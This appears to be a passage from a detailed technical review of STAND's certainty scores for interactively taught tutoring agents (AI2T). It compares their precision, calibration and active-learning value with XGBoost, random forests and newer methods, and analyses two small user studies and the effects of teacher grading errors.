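XGBoost equaled or beat STAND in every row. Among actions scored at 90% or above, STAND was wrong about four times as often as XGBoost on the addition task and seven times as often on the fractions task. At exactly 100%, the two were equal on fractions and almost equal on addition, where about one in 500 of STAND's 100% scores was wrong. These results do not support a claim that STAND's high scores are more reliable than XGBoost's.

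STAND did clearly better than the random forest among actions scored at 100%. The forest's 100% scores were less precise than all its scores of 90% or above, possibly because a new agent may have no negative examples. Every tree then predicts "correct" for every action, and the forest scores them all at 100%. In the same situation, STAND would give a lower score to an action that lacked some of the features shared by the correct examples. XGBoost's penalty would keep its scores down until it had more evidence.

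Forests tend to have the opposite problem once their training data includes both kinds of example. They reach 100% only if every tree agrees, and a few trees often disagree because each is trained on a different random sample. scikit-learn's guide quotes Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, who give this as the reason forests seldom produce probabilities near 0% or 100%.

The table does not include how often each algorithm gives a score of 100%, which matters as much as its precision at that score. Suppose one agent gives 100% to ten of 1,000 correct actions and to no incorrect ones. Its precision is perfect, but its teacher would hardly ever see a screen full of 100% scores and might never stop teaching. Another agent gives 100% to 900 of the correct actions and to two incorrect ones. Its precision is 99.8%, but its scores are far more useful for deciding when to stop. XGBoost could resemble the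 first agent and STAND the second, or the two algorithms could be similar.

A perfect record is also stronger evidence when it covers more scores. By the 3/n rule, if 30 scores of 100% contained no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 10%. With 3,000 scores, that limit would fall to 0.1%. Both limits assume that errors are independent, but errors within a lesson tend to cluster.

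The precision of all proposed actions, whatever their scores, is also missing. After 50 addition problems, STAND's average completeness was 96%, so nearly everything it proposed then must have been correct. A high score adds little information when almost all proposals are right. The precision of high scores during the first 20 problems would be more useful, because that is when a teacher is likely to be deciding whether to stop.

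### Is 93% precision better than 98%?

Weitekamp and colleagues acknowledge that XGBoost had the highest precision, but they call STAND's precision of 93% to 96% for scores of 90% and above "arguably a desirable property" because it is closer to 90%. On this view, STAND's scores are better calibrated than XGBoost's, which are too low for how often XGBoost is right.

A calibrated algorithm's precision should match its average score in the band. The argument would therefore be sound if most of the scores were close to 90%, but the band runs up to 100%. If XGBoost's scores averaged 98%, its precision of 98.35% in addition would mean it was almost perfectly calibrated.

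STAND's figures show why the distribution of scores within the band matters. For addition, scores of exactly 100% were right 99.81% of the time, while all scores in the band were right 93.19% of the time. If half the scores in the band were exactly 100%, the other half must have been right only about 87% of the time, so those scores were too high, since each was at least 90%. The same would be true if more than about a third of the scores in the band were 100%. For fractions, the corresponding share is 57%.

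The reply is therefore possible but unproven. The *STAND* paper of 2026 tests calibration more directly.

Better calibration might also not help the teacher much here, because an action that STAND scores in the 90s is more likely to be wrong than one that XGBoost scores in the 90s. Following the advice to keep teaching until every score reaches 100% avoids most of this risk, because STAND's precision was much higher at 100%.

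### Did the low scores show what to teach next?

If low scores identify gaps in what the agent has learned, an agent should learn faster by practicing on the problems it is least certain about. Weitekamp and colleagues tested this with active learning. Some agents received random problems as before, while others used their scores to choose each new problem from a random pool. The researchers then calculated how much of the remaining gap to 100% completeness the choice of problems had closed:

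utility = (completeness with choice − completeness without) ÷ (100% − completeness without)

If agents reach 90% with random problems, the utility is 0.5 when choosing their own problems gets them to 95%, and -0.5 when it gets them only to 85%.

In the addition lessons, STAND's utility became positive after problem 40 and peaked at nearly 0.5 around problem 80. In the fraction lessons, it was high after problem 60. The random forest gained something from choosing its own problems, both in the early addition lessons and throughout the fraction lessons. XGBoost's utility was consistently negative in both subjects, so its agents would have learned more from random problems.

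XGBoost had the most precise high scores but the least useful low ones. A teacher who used its low scores to decide what to teach next could have slowed the agent's learning. Its low scores may have picked out unusual problems that did little to prepare the model for the random problems in the holdout set.

STAND's gains were small in absolute terms because its agents were already close to complete by the time they appeared. After 50 fraction problems, the agents averaged 99.91% completeness even with random practice, so a high utility after problem 60 meant fixing errors in fewer than one problem state in 1,000. On the addition problems, closing half of the remaining gap at problem 80 would have raised completeness by roughly one or two points. The random forest had much more room to improve. After 20 addition problems, a utility of only 0.1 would have raised its completeness by 3.6 points.

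Weitekamp and colleagues suggest that nearly any new problem helps early in a lesson, so choosing carefully makes little difference until only edge cases remain. That is plausible, and those last few edge cases are worth finding for a tutor that has to be correct in every state. Agents with process-learning reach that stage much sooner, averaging more than 99% completeness after 20 problems in both subjects. Low scores might then be useful within a lesson of ordinary length, but the active-learning test used only the slower agents.

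## The 2026 version of STAND and its tests

The 2024 score used only the larger of two averages, so an action could score +75% despite strong evidence against it. Weitekamp and colleagues published a new version of STAND at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, with a formula that lowers the score when leaves disagree, and tested it on harder data. XGBoost's high scores were the most precise in the 2024 simulations, but on the new data its scores were much less reliable than STAND's.

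### A score with two parts

The 2024 formula scored an action only on the bounding conditions of the leaves it reached. The 2026 formula also scores it on the questions that lead to those leaves. It gives one number for the label "correct" and another for "incorrect":

certainty = leaf evidence × general agreement

Leaf evidence comes from the bounding conditions. Each leaf has a weight, and its overlap is the weighted share of its bounding conditions that the action satisfies. For each label:

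leaf evidence = sum of (weight × overlap) over that label's leaves ÷ sum of the weights of all the leaves reached

Suppose an action reaches a positive leaf with a weight of 0.8 and an overlap of 0.9, and a negative leaf with a weight of 0.4 and an overlap of 0.5. The leaf evidence is 0.72 ÷ 1.2 = 0.60 for "correct" and 0.20 ÷ 1.2 = 0.17 for "incorrect".

General agreement is the weighted share of path segments that an action satisfies. A path segment is one answer to one question on the way to a leaf. Because STAND joins branches that select the same examples, several segments can lead to the same place, and an action may satisfy only some of them. In a seven-example illustration from Weitekamp and colleagues, either of two answers, followed by either of two more, leads to the same leaf. An action that satisfies three of those four segments can still reach the leaf, but the fourth question,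 which also fits the earlier examples, would send it elsewhere. The action's general agreement would be 75% if the four segments had equal weight.

If the action with two leaves has a general agreement of 0.75, its certainty is 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45 for "correct" and 0.17 × 0.75 = 0.125 for "incorrect". The agent predicts "correct" because 0.45 is larger. The 2024 formula would have scored the same action at +90%.

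The two numbers add up to 57.5%, whereas ordinary probabilities for two labels add up to 100%. Dividing each number by their total would raise "correct" to 78% whatever the general agreement was, because agreement multiplies both numbers and would cancel out.

Rescaling would also hide the difference between an unfamiliar action and a disputed one. An action unlike any earlier example might get 5% for each label, and one that closely resembles both correct and incorrect examples might get 45% for each. After rescaling, both actions would get 50% for each label. A score of zero in MYCIN was ambiguous in the same way, because it could mean either that there was no evidence or that the evidence for and against was balanced.

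A teacher who sees only the larger number still can't tell how much the action overlaps with the negative leaf. The 0.45 in the example depends on that leaf's weight but not on its overlap. If the action satisfied all of the leaf's conditions instead of half, "correct" would stay at 0.45 while "incorrect" would double to 0.25.

### Giving small leaves less weight

A leaf with two examples is weaker evidence than a leaf with ten. In the 2026 version, the weight of a leaf with N examples is:

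leaf weight = (1 − shortfall) ÷ (1 + 50 ÷ N)

A leaf with ten examples has a weight of about 0.17 and a leaf with two has about 0.04, so the larger leaf counts more than four times as much. The shortfall applies to leaves that depend on a question slightly worse than the best one. STAND's 10% tolerance for such questions shrinks to zero as a node approaches 50 examples. A leaf that needs a 4% tolerance loses 4% of its weight.

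The bounding conditions also have weights, which estimate how likely every example of that kind is to really share the feature. In a leaf with a single example, the weights range from 0.50 to 0.83, depending on how common the feature is among similar examples higher in the tree. With ten examples, the range narrows to 0.88 to 0.96, so a feature shared by accident counts nearly as much as one that matters. The weights therefore do little to fix a weakness of the 2024 score, in which missing one crucial condition out of 33 lowered an action's score by only three points. General agreement can help if a question about the missing condition lies on the path.

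STAND calculates some of these quantities with hierarchical shrinkage, a technique that Agarwal, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Shrinkage*, introduced for decision trees. It pulls an estimate based on few examples toward the estimates in the larger groups above it. The calculation starts with the average at the top of the tree and adds the change at each step down, after reducing it:

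reduced change = change ÷ (1 + λ ÷ number of examples in the group above)

Suppose that 50% of 20 examples are correct. A first question selects five of them, of which 80% are correct, and a second selects two of those five, both correct. With λ at 25, the 30-point increase from 50% to 80% shrinks to 13.3 points, and the 20-point increase from 80% to 100% shrinks to 3.3. The estimate for the last group is 50 + 13.3 + 3.3 = 67%, rather than 100%. If every group were ten times as large, the estimate would be 90%.

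XGBoost's simpler penalty pulls each leaf straight toward the overall average, by an amount that depends only on the size of the leaf. With the same two examples and the same λ, it would give 54%, because it doesn't use the group of five in between. Agarwal and colleagues found that hierarchical shrinkage predicted better on the real datasets where they compared the two.

They shrank the predictions in the leaves. Weitekamp and colleagues thought this would almost certainly not help when every grade is right and a perfect precondition exists, so they instead shrank the estimates that STAND uses to choose its questions.

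Suppose a rule has 20 examples, ten correct and ten incorrect, and a node directly below the top holds four of them, two of each kind. Features A and B both separate those four perfectly. Among all 20, A appears in nine of the correct examples and one of the incorrect ones. B appears in five of each, so its success with the four is probably a coincidence.

On the four examples alone, features A and B tie because each reduces the Gini impurity from 0.5 to 0. With λ at 25, STAND estimates that 94% of examples with A are correct, compared with 72% of those with B. The impurity then falls to 0.10 for A but only to 0.40 for B, so STAND keeps A and drops B.

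### Three real tasks and one artificial one

Weitekamp and colleagues tested the new version on fraction arithmetic, three-digit addition, a strategy game and artificial data. For fractions and addition, they used AI2T agents that learned whole procedures from demonstrations, unlike most of the agents in the 2024 simulations.

In the game, Dice Adventure, three players cooperate as a human, a dwarf and a giant. Each must find an orb on a partly hidden map and carry it back to a tower. The researchers gave VAL, another system for teaching agents interactively, a complete set of rules for winning, then removed their preconditions. The agent had to relearn the preconditions from grades that the original rules supplied. The researchers ran each of the three tasks 40 times.

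The artificial data was meant to be harder, so that the best methods would not all score close to 100%. Each of the 100 runs had 100 training examples, 400 features and 2,000 holdout examples. The correct precondition had the form "(these conditions) or (those conditions)", with an average of two conditions on each side. Irrelevant features tended to occur together, as they do on a real screen, and many incorrect examples missed the precondition by a single condition. Only 20 of the training examples were incorrect, and most of those came early, as in a real lesson.

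The comparison methods again included decision trees, random forests and XGBoost. They also included VSSM, a version-space method that can learn preconditions containing an "or", and a neural network with three layers of 100 units. The table gives each method's accuracy after 100 artificial examples. It also gives two kinds of recurring error, averaged over every retraining: accepting actions the agent had previously rejected correctly, and rejecting actions it had previously accepted correctly.

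| Method | Accuracy | Wrongly accepted again | Wrongly rejected again |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAND with shrinkage | 92.8% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| STAND | 90.0% | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| Decision tree | 88.6% | 7.3% | 3.8% |
| Decision tree with shrinkage | 87.8% | 8.9% | 4.3% |
| XGBoost | 84.8% | 3.4% | 0.8% |
| Neural network | 56.7% | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| Random forest | 56.2% | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| VSSM | 55.5% | 0.04% | 0.03% |

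STAND with shrinkage beat XGBoost by 8 points, more than four standard errors of the difference if the runs were independent. Without shrinkage, STAND beat a single decision tree by 1.4 points, less than one standard error, so that lead could be due to chance. Keeping all the good questions did not clearly improve accuracy on its own here, but it made errors much less likely to come back.

Results also varied widely between runs. The standard error of 1.1 points for STAND implies a standard deviation of about 11 points across the 100 runs. No run can exceed 100%, so some agents must have scored far below the 92.8% average. A teacher has only one agent, which could be one of these.

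About half of the holdout examples were correct, so an agent that accepted everything would have scored about 50%. The random forest, the neural network and VSSM did only slightly better, so their low recurrence rates are not evidence that they learn well. A method whose predictions hardly change has few chances to bring back old errors, but it also isn't learning much.

Wrongly accepting an action again is worse for a teacher than wrongly rejecting one, because she may not notice the mistake. At 2.2% per retraining, a corrected mistake would have about a 20% chance of returning over the next ten examples, compared with 53% for a decision tree. These estimates are rough because they treat each retraining as independent.

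### What the scores showed on the artificial data

Weitekamp and colleagues changed their measure of productive monotonicity to count only score changes of more than two percentage points, which removes many of the tiny movements that could distort the 2024 figures. After about the first ten examples, 60% to 70% of STAND's changes were toward the true label, compared with not much above 50% for the rival methods.

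The new threshold is probably too low to remove all the noise from a random forest's scores, because chance alone can move them by about four points each time the forest retrains. But the forest learned so little from this data that its scores had few real gains to reflect.

The researchers also grouped STAND's proposed actions into narrow bands by certainty score and measured the share that were correct in each band. The scores closely matched those shares. With shrinkage, 99.71% of the actions scored at 100% were correct. Comparing narrow bands tests calibration better than the 2024 figures, which covered all scores of 90% or above together.

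An error rate of 0.29% is low for a single action but adds up over a whole tutor. If the errors were independent, a set of about 240 different actions, all scored at 100%, would have an even chance of containing at least one mistake.

In the active learning test, each agent chose as its next example the one it was least certain about, from a pool twice the size of the usual training set. STAND with shrinkage gained the most from this over the first 20 examples, and XGBoost gained about as much after that. In the 2024 simulations, STAND gained mostly late in the lesson, and XGBoost did worse than it did with random problems.

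The gain is again relative to the remaining error, so the same gain can mean different increases in accuracy. Removing a fifth of the error at the end of training would raise XGBoost's accuracy from 84.8% to 87.8%, but STAND's only from 92.8% to 94.2%.

### What happened on the real tasks

STAND learned the real preconditions quickly. With shrinkage, its average accuracy after 25 examples was 99.5% in Dice Adventure, 99.9% in fractions and 99.4% in addition. A decision tree, the next best tree method, reached 98.8% in fractions and 95.4% in addition.

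The number of agents with perfect holdout accuracy varied much more, from 39 of 40 in Dice Adventure to 35 of 40 in fractions and only 16 of 40 in addition. If these counts and the averages come from the same point in training, the one imperfect Dice Adventure agent accounts for the whole shortfall in that domain's average, so its accuracy would be about 80%. The 24 imperfect addition agents would each have been wrong on only about 1% of actions. A teacher would easily notice that the Dice Adventure agent was unfinished, but she might mistake the addition agents for finished.

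The 16 of 40 is lower than the 2024 result, when all 40 addition agents with process-learning became complete, probably mainly because the newer agents had less training. Weitekamp and colleagues trained the 2024 agents on 100 whole problems, each with several steps to grade. They also measured completeness rather than accuracy on individual actions.

In a summary for general readers, Weitekamp and colleagues describe STAND as "very good at knowing when it is done learning". A direct test would be to check whether any of the 24 imperfect addition agents scored every proposal on a typical problem at 100%. If many did, their teachers would have stopped too early. The published counts are not broken down by certainty score, so they do not settle the question.

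The evidence about the scores themselves also comes mostly from the artificial data, including the figures of 60% to 70% for productive monotonicity and 99.71% for precision. An appendix plots the same two measures for the three real tasks, but it has no active-learning plots for them, and the paper's discussion and stated figures concern the artificial task. An action scored at 100% in a fractions lesson may therefore not have the same 0.29% chance of being wrong.

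### Why XGBoost did better in 2024

In the 2024 simulations, actions that XGBoost scored at 90% or above were correct more than 98% of the time. In the 2026 tests, its scores matched its precision poorly. The data differed in ways that affect XGBoost's scores, so the two results are compatible.

The 2024 agents got nearly everything right by the end, so most of their high-scoring actions were bound to be correct. On the artificial task, XGBoost was still wrong on 15% of the holdout examples at the end of training, so it made many more mistakes that could receive a high score.

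The share of correct examples also fell, from 80% in training to about half in the holdout set. Suppose a method's probabilities are perfectly calibrated for the training mix, so that an action scored at 90% has odds of 9 to 1 of being correct. In the holdout set, the ratio of correct to incorrect examples is about a quarter of what it was in training, so those odds fall to about 9 to 4, and only about 69% of such actions would be correct. If a method had learned nothing and scored every action at 80%, about half of the actions would be correct.

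STAND's score depends more on which features an action shares with earlier examples than on how many correct examples there were, so this change should affect it less. That would be an advantage in teaching, where negative examples become rare. But some of the competing methods' poor calibration may come from the change in the mix of examples rather than from a flaw in ensembles, and standard techniques can correct for that change, such as giving the rarer examples more weight in training.

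The measures also differ, so a method whose scores are too low does well on the 2024 test of precision but badly on a test of calibration.

### Were the comparisons fair?

The rival methods ran with scikit-learn's default settings. Weitekamp and colleagues report that a simple grid search, which tries out combinations of settings, found no benefit in changing them. They did not recalibrate the rivals' probabilities before comparing them. This is realistic for a short lesson, but it makes the comparison less informative about which method has the better underlying information.

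STAND had more tuning than the other methods. The researchers chose its three shrinkage settings by looking at accuracy, productive monotonicity, recurring errors and precision at high certainty, then reported results on the same measures. This tends to inflate the tuned method's results, although STAND without shrinkage still beat XGBoost by about five points in accuracy. Shrinkage didn't help a single decision tree, and the researchers didn't try it on the random forest. Agarwal and colleagues had found that applying their version of shrinkage to each tree in a forest often improved accuracy.

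The form of the artificial task also suits STAND. The task's preconditions combine a few exact conditions with "and" and "or", and STAND can represent such rules perfectly.

The simulated grading contained no mistakes, but a real teacher will sometimes mark a correct action as incorrect. The closest test of this used six public datasets, most of which no rule can separate perfectly. Average accuracy across the six was 88.6% for XGBoost, 88.2% for the random forest, 87.3% for STAND, 86.4% for STAND with shrinkage and 85.8% for the decision tree.

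Those results show that STAND keeps working when the data is noisy. The differences between methods mean little, since some of the test sets had only 20 to 60 cases. The datasets also don't resemble a lesson in which a teacher makes an occasional mistake. The researchers reported only accuracy on them, not whether high certainty scores remained reliable.

One of the six, a set of 958 tic-tac-toe positions, had no noise. The forest and XGBoost both got 97.9% right on it, while STAND got 93.8%. Three in a row can occur along eight lines, so the rule has to join more alternatives with "or" than the rules in the artificial task do. STAND's advantage may therefore depend on short preconditions and few examples.

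### Newer methods for small tables

XGBoost was a natural comparison for STAND in 2024, but stronger methods for small tables now exist. The best known is TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on a huge number of artificial datasets. Given a table of labeled examples and a new case, it outputs a probability for that case without further training.

According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report by the model's developer, Prior Labs, models of this kind now outperform boosted trees such as XGBoost on small to medium-sized standard benchmarks. The second version of TabPFN already handled up to 500 features, so STAND's artificial task, with 100 examples and 400 features, would have been within its range.

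No published study appears to compare STAND with TabPFN, and evidence from other tasks is mixed. *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026) reports that TabPFN had the best average rank for calibration among the methods tested, while tree-based methods ranked poorly. The inputs were numerical summaries of images and text, not the exact features of a tutor's screen. Temperature scaling, a simple form of recalibration, lowered the other methods' calibration error to TabPFN's level on one measure. This is another reason to include recalibrated versions of competing methods in the tests of STAND.

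Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models*, compared TabPFN with Gaussian processes at predicting numbers rather than labels. Gaussian processes are a classical method that, in its usual form, assumes similar inputs give similar outputs. With little data, they were often more accurate than TabPFN and gave better uncertainty ranges. On one smooth test function with 100 training points, the Gaussian process's typical error was about 1% of the spread of the outcomes, compared with 51% for TabPFN. TabPFN was more accurate on another function.

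A method whose assumptions fit the task can beat a more general one when examples are scarce. STAND assumes that an exact rule exists, which is true for most tutors, so it might keep an advantage over TabPFN in short lessons.

TabPFN's calibration also depends on its assumptions. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) explains that the calibration holds only for tasks that resemble the artificial datasets used in training. *TabCUQ* (2026) describes those datasets as split at random into labeled examples and test cases. A teacher's examples are not a random sample, and her negative examples become rarer over time, so TabPFN could be overconfident for the same reason as XGBoost.

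Speed matters too, because the teacher waits while the agent updates its preconditions and scores. In the 2024 paper, Weitekamp and colleagues reported that refreshing the display rarely took more than 0.3 seconds with STAND, but took a second or more with a random forest or XGBoost. Johnson and colleagues measured about 1.4 seconds for TabPFN on a graphics card and about 20 seconds on an ordinary processor, with 100 training points and 5,000 test cases. A teacher's screen has far fewer than 5,000 actions to score, so the delay would be shorter.

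### Sets of all near-optimal trees

The methods most similar to STAND collect a Rashomon set, which is every decision tree that fits the data almost as well as the best one. *REALITrees* (Nguyen, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) uses such a set for active learning. It scores each tree by its error rate plus a penalty for every leaf, keeps all the trees within a chosen margin of the best score, and gives better trees a larger vote. It then selects for labeling the example on which the weighted votes are most divided.

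Nguyen and colleagues compared this with committees of 100 random-forest trees on 20 public datasets. Their method was more efficient on many of them and more consistent overall. It often needed fewer than half as many labels as random selection to reach 70% of the possible improvement, while the forest committees sometimes needed more than twice as many. This supports the idea behind STAND that disagreement among all the good explanations is more informative than disagreement among randomly varied trees.

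The two methods keep different trees. STAND builds its trees one split at a time and keeps only splits that look good immediately. Suppose an action is right when exactly one of two boxes is filled. Knowing whether one box is filled doesn't help predict whether the action is right, so STAND has no basis for splitting on either box first. A search through all small trees would find the rule. One of Nguyen and colleagues' tests used a rule of this form alongside 18 irrelevant features, and their method was more accurate than the forest committees when most of the labels followed the rule.

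The disadvantage is the amount of computation, since the number of possible trees grows steeply with the number of features, and a tutor's screen can have hundreds. Nguyen and colleagues limited the trees that choose examples to a depth of five questions. The algorithm they used, described in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025), finds trees in order of quality, so it can stop after a fixed number. Many of the trees may also be different ways of writing the same rule, and *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025) warns that these copies can distort the measure of disagreement.

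No one appears to have directly compared STAND with a complete set of near-optimal trees either. Nguyen and colleagues measured how fast their method learned, not whether the actions it was 100% sure of were right, so their results do not show which of the two would give a teacher the more reliable score.

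## What people did with the scores when they taught AI2T

In the simulated lessons, the teacher was a program that never made a mistake. For the AI2T paper, Weitekamp and colleagues also ran two studies with ten people each. Each participant taught an agent three-digit addition and then, if time allowed, fraction arithmetic. Participants stopped teaching when they believed the agent would handle any new problem correctly, and the researchers then measured its completeness on 100 holdout problems.

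The participants worked over video calls of up to 90 minutes and thought aloud. None had used AI2T before, so the addition lesson also served as practice. The researchers answered questions and warned anyone who began to teach a different procedure from the one the tutor needed. They suggested using varied problems and continuing at least until the agent seemed to stop making mistakes, but they refused to say when to stop.

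The researchers also never pointed out the certainty scores, because they wanted to see whether people would notice and understand them unaided. The studies therefore provide little evidence about how well the scores would work for teachers who had been told what they mean.

### The first study: nobody noticed the scores

The first ten participants were graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University, eight of them in educational technology programs. They used an early version of AI2T that showed the scores only on the edges of the solution graph. No one mentioned the scores while working or in the interview afterwards, and those the researchers asked said they had not noticed them.

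This study therefore shows how well people judged an agent's readiness without the scores. Only five of the 18 agents they taught were perfect on the holdout problems.

Three of the ten addition agents were perfect, and the median completeness was 95%. The addition task was simplified so that the student writes a 0 whenever there is nothing to carry. Two participants spent more than half the session on addition and never started fractions. Two of the eight fraction agents were perfect, and the median completeness was 89%. Nobody taught a perfect agent in both subjects.

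Some participants had trouble with the graph. The four steps of converting two fractions can be done in 24 orders, which appeared in the graph as diverging paths. Most participants tried to grade every path, which some found tedious. Others jumped between states and left some of the agent's proposals ungraded.

### What changed before the second study

Weitekamp and colleagues then gave the agent process-learning, which organizes its rules into procedures such as "convert both fractions, then add them". The agent at first follows the order of steps the teacher demonstrated, and it relaxes that order when she shows that other orders are allowed. Without process-learning, the teacher has to mark out-of-order proposals as incorrect, often across dozens of problems.

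An older system, Sierra, also had a component of this kind, according to *Decomposed Inductive Procedure Learning* (2025). Sierra needed a carefully ordered series of lessons and could fail completely without one. AI2T learns the same procedures regardless of problem order, which matters when untrained people choose the problems.

The interface also changed for the second study. The graph now grouped steps that can come in any order, so there were far fewer states to visit, and a new window listed the agent's proposals with their scores. Participants consistently worked through this list and graded every proposal before moving on.

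### The second study

The new participants were five graduate students from Carnegie Mellon, four biology graduate students from Arizona State University and one professional author of tutoring software. Six of the ten rated their programming experience at 2 out of 5. This time they taught the normal form of addition, in which the student leaves the carry box blank if there is nothing to carry.

Eight of the ten addition agents were perfect, as were five of the ten fraction agents. People taught for a median of 22 minutes in each subject, using a median of 11 problems for addition and 15 for fractions. In the 2020 study of an earlier agent, Weitekamp and colleagues found a median teaching time of 41 minutes for addition and no perfect agents.

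At the end of the session, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed the scores and considered them when deciding to stop. Five had noticed them, and four of those had used them.

| Participant | Certainty scores | Addition completeness | Fraction completeness | Fraction problems taught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Used | 100% | 100% | 18 |
| 7 | Used | 100% | 100% | 14 |
| 9 | Used | 100% | 100% | 18 |
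| 4 | Used | 100% | 88.5% | 13 |
| 10 | Noticed, not used | 100% | 100% | 21 |
| 1 | Not noticed | 100% | 100% | 20 |
| 6 | Not noticed | 100% | 98.9% | 10 |
| 3 | Not noticed | 100% | 96.3% | 16 |
| 5 | Not noticed | 91.0% | 40.2% | 9 |
| 8 | Not noticed | 89.2% | 38.7% | 14 |

Participants 5 and 8 made teaching mistakes that they never fixed. Everyone else got a perfect addition agent, with or without the scores, so the addition results cannot show any benefit from using them. The researchers also chose the first seven addition problems for everyone. They set no problems for fractions, so fractions are the better test of whether people can choose their own examples and tell when the agent is ready.

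The four who used the scores said they took a low score to mean the agent needed more practice on similar problems. Participant 2 said that without the low scores on problems the agent had seemed to know, "I definitely would have stopped teaching it earlier." This participant spent 32 minutes on fractions, longer than anyone else, and ended with a perfect agent.

Participant 4 also used the scores but stopped after 13 fraction problems and 17 minutes, with an agent that was right in only 88.5% of states. Weitekamp and colleagues found no uncaught mistakes in the recording of this lesson, so they think the agent needed more problems. Three people stopped too early in this way, and only Participant 4 reported using the scores. Participant 4 also knew that AI2T had recently become faster at learning, and may have expected it to need less teaching than it did.

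Participant 4 may have seen scores below 100% and decided they were high enough to stop, in which case clearer instructions would help. Or all the scores on the screen may have been 100% while the agent was still incomplete, in which case clearer instructions would make no difference. Weitekamp and colleagues favor the first explanation. They write that participants who strictly treated any score below 100% as a sign of incompleteness taught enough problems. But they do not report which scores each participant saw before stopping. A log of those scores would show how often an incomplete agent displays only 100% scores.

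### Did the scores make the difference?

Three of the four people who used the scores taught perfect agents in both subjects, compared with two of the other six. With so few people, the difference could easily be luck.

Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, gives the chance of a split at least this uneven if using the scores was unrelated to success. There are 210 ways to pick four of the ten participants, and 110 of them include either at least three of the five successful participants or at most one. The two-sided p-value is therefore 110/210, or about 0.52, which is no evidence of a difference.

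Much of the gap also comes from participants 5 and 8, who did not notice the scores. Without them, the comparison is three out of four against two out of four. Leaving them out is fair only if the scores would not have exposed their mistakes.

If the scores helped by persuading people to keep teaching, those who used them should have taught more problems. Participants who used the scores taught an average of 15.8 fraction problems, and the others taught 15. More teaching seems to have helped in general. Among the eight participants without uncorrected mistakes, the five with perfect fraction agents had taught a median of 18 problems, while the other three had taught 10, 13 and 16.

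Noticing the scores was more strongly associated with success than using them was. Four of the five people who noticed the scores succeeded in both subjects, compared with one of the five who didn't notice them (p ≈ 0.21). Participant 10 noticed the scores but did not use them, and still taught two perfect agents. Perhaps people who notice a small percentage on a busy screen also grade more carefully.

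Comparing the two studies doesn't isolate the effect of the scores either, because the second study had a better learning algorithm, a simpler graph, the new window, different participants and a harder form of addition. The redesign as a whole probably helped, since five of ten people succeeded in both subjects, compared with none of the ten in the first study (p ≈ 0.03). Weitekamp and colleagues think much of the improvement came from process-learning, because it made a large difference in their simulations. They think the interface also played a large part.

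The researchers nevertheless call the interviews a "strong preliminary indication" that the scores had the intended effect. The interviews are good evidence that the scores influenced when some people stopped teaching, but much weaker evidence that the agents turned out better as a result. The researchers say a randomized experiment could provide stronger statistical evidence.

Such an experiment would show the scores to half the participants and hide them from the rest, with everything else the same. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, it would need roughly 25 people in each group if the true success rates were 75% and 33%, or about 100 in each group if they were 70% and 50%. Researchers have run a controlled experiment on this kind of display with a game-playing agent.

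### Real lessons are much shorter than simulated ones

Weitekamp and colleagues argue that their simulations show that the scores reflect learning, so people trained to interpret them could use them to judge whether teaching is complete. For addition, the length of real lessons weakens this argument. Participants taught a median of 11 addition problems, but in the 2024 simulations, most changes in the addition scores during the first 60 problems were in the wrong direction. At the participants' pace of about two minutes per problem, 60 problems would have taken about two hours, longer than the session.

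The agents in those simulations lacked process-learning, so they learned much more slowly than the ones people taught in the second study. Simulated agents with process-learning were closer to complete after 20 addition problems than those without it were after 100.

If the misleading period ends once the agent has learned a certain amount, regardless of how many problems that takes, it should be over by problem 20 in the faster agents, though perhaps not by problem 11. The AI2T paper does not report productive monotonicity for agents with process-learning. The 2026 *STAND* paper plots it for such agents, but with the new formula, so the results may not apply to the scores that participants saw.

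The early addition scores probably did little harm in the second study, since every participant who avoided lasting mistakes still taught a perfect addition agent. Participants found fractions harder, but the simulated scores for fractions did not have the same early problem.

Productive monotonicity measures whether scores move in the right direction, but the four participants who used the scores described looking for low ones, so it also doesn't quite fit what they did. For them, it matters more whether an unfinished agent gives a low score to something on the screen. An agent could do this even if its scores rose and fell misleadingly, as long as some stayed below 100% until it was complete.

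People can also use low scores to choose what to teach next, but in the simulations this helped STAND only after 40 or more problems, and those agents again lacked process-learning. No participant in the second study taught more than 14 addition problems or 21 fraction problems.

The simulated agents could also search a pool of random problems for the lowest score. A person using AI2T sees scores only for a problem she has already entered, so she has to guess which new problem will reveal a weakness. AI2T could run this search for her and suggest a problem, which would be closer to what the simulations tested.

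### When the teacher is wrong

Participants 5 and 8 ended with fraction agents that were right in only about 40% of states. Both had also made uncorrected mistakes when teaching addition, where their agents were right in about 90% of states. This happened even though a researcher was watching and would speak up if someone started teaching the wrong procedure.

When demonstrating, a teacher can enter a wrong value or accept the wrong formula for a correct value. The agent then learns a faulty rule, which Weitekamp and colleagues describe as one of the more damaging kinds of mistake. The teacher can also grade a correct action as incorrect, or an incorrect one as correct.

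Certainty scores offer limited protection, because they measure how well an action agrees with the lessons. If the lessons differ from what the teacher meant, a wrong action can agree with them perfectly.

The conversion example from earlier shows how one wrong click can make the agent certain of a mistake. After three correct additions with different denominators and one incorrect case, 1/4 + 2/4, the agent proposed converting the fractions in 1/2 × 1/3 with a score of +50%. Suppose the teacher accidentally clicks "correct". The correct examples no longer all have a plus sign, so STAND drops that condition and keeps only the one they still share, different denominators. The agent will now propose converting in every multiplication with different denominators, with a score of +100%.

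The teacher may notice the error at the next such multiplication, but marking that conversion incorrect does not undo the earlier grade. If she marks converting incorrect in 3/5 × 2/7, STAND must find a precondition that rules it out there but still allows it in 1/2 × 1/3. The test that best separates all six examples is whether the second numerator is 1, which has nothing to do with converting, so converting in 3/5 × 1/7 would still score +100%.

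Weitekamp and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes teachers catch all their own mistakes. They suggest an interface that lets teachers review their past demonstrations and grades. They also propose letting teachers edit or delete a whole faulty rule. In the studies, teachers had to find and delete every example that supported the rule.

Wrong grades are harder to find. Weitekamp and colleagues propose that STAND flag examples that may have been graded wrongly. A wrongly graded example may end up alone in a leaf, away from the examples it resembles. The agent could then show it to the teacher and ask her to check the grade.

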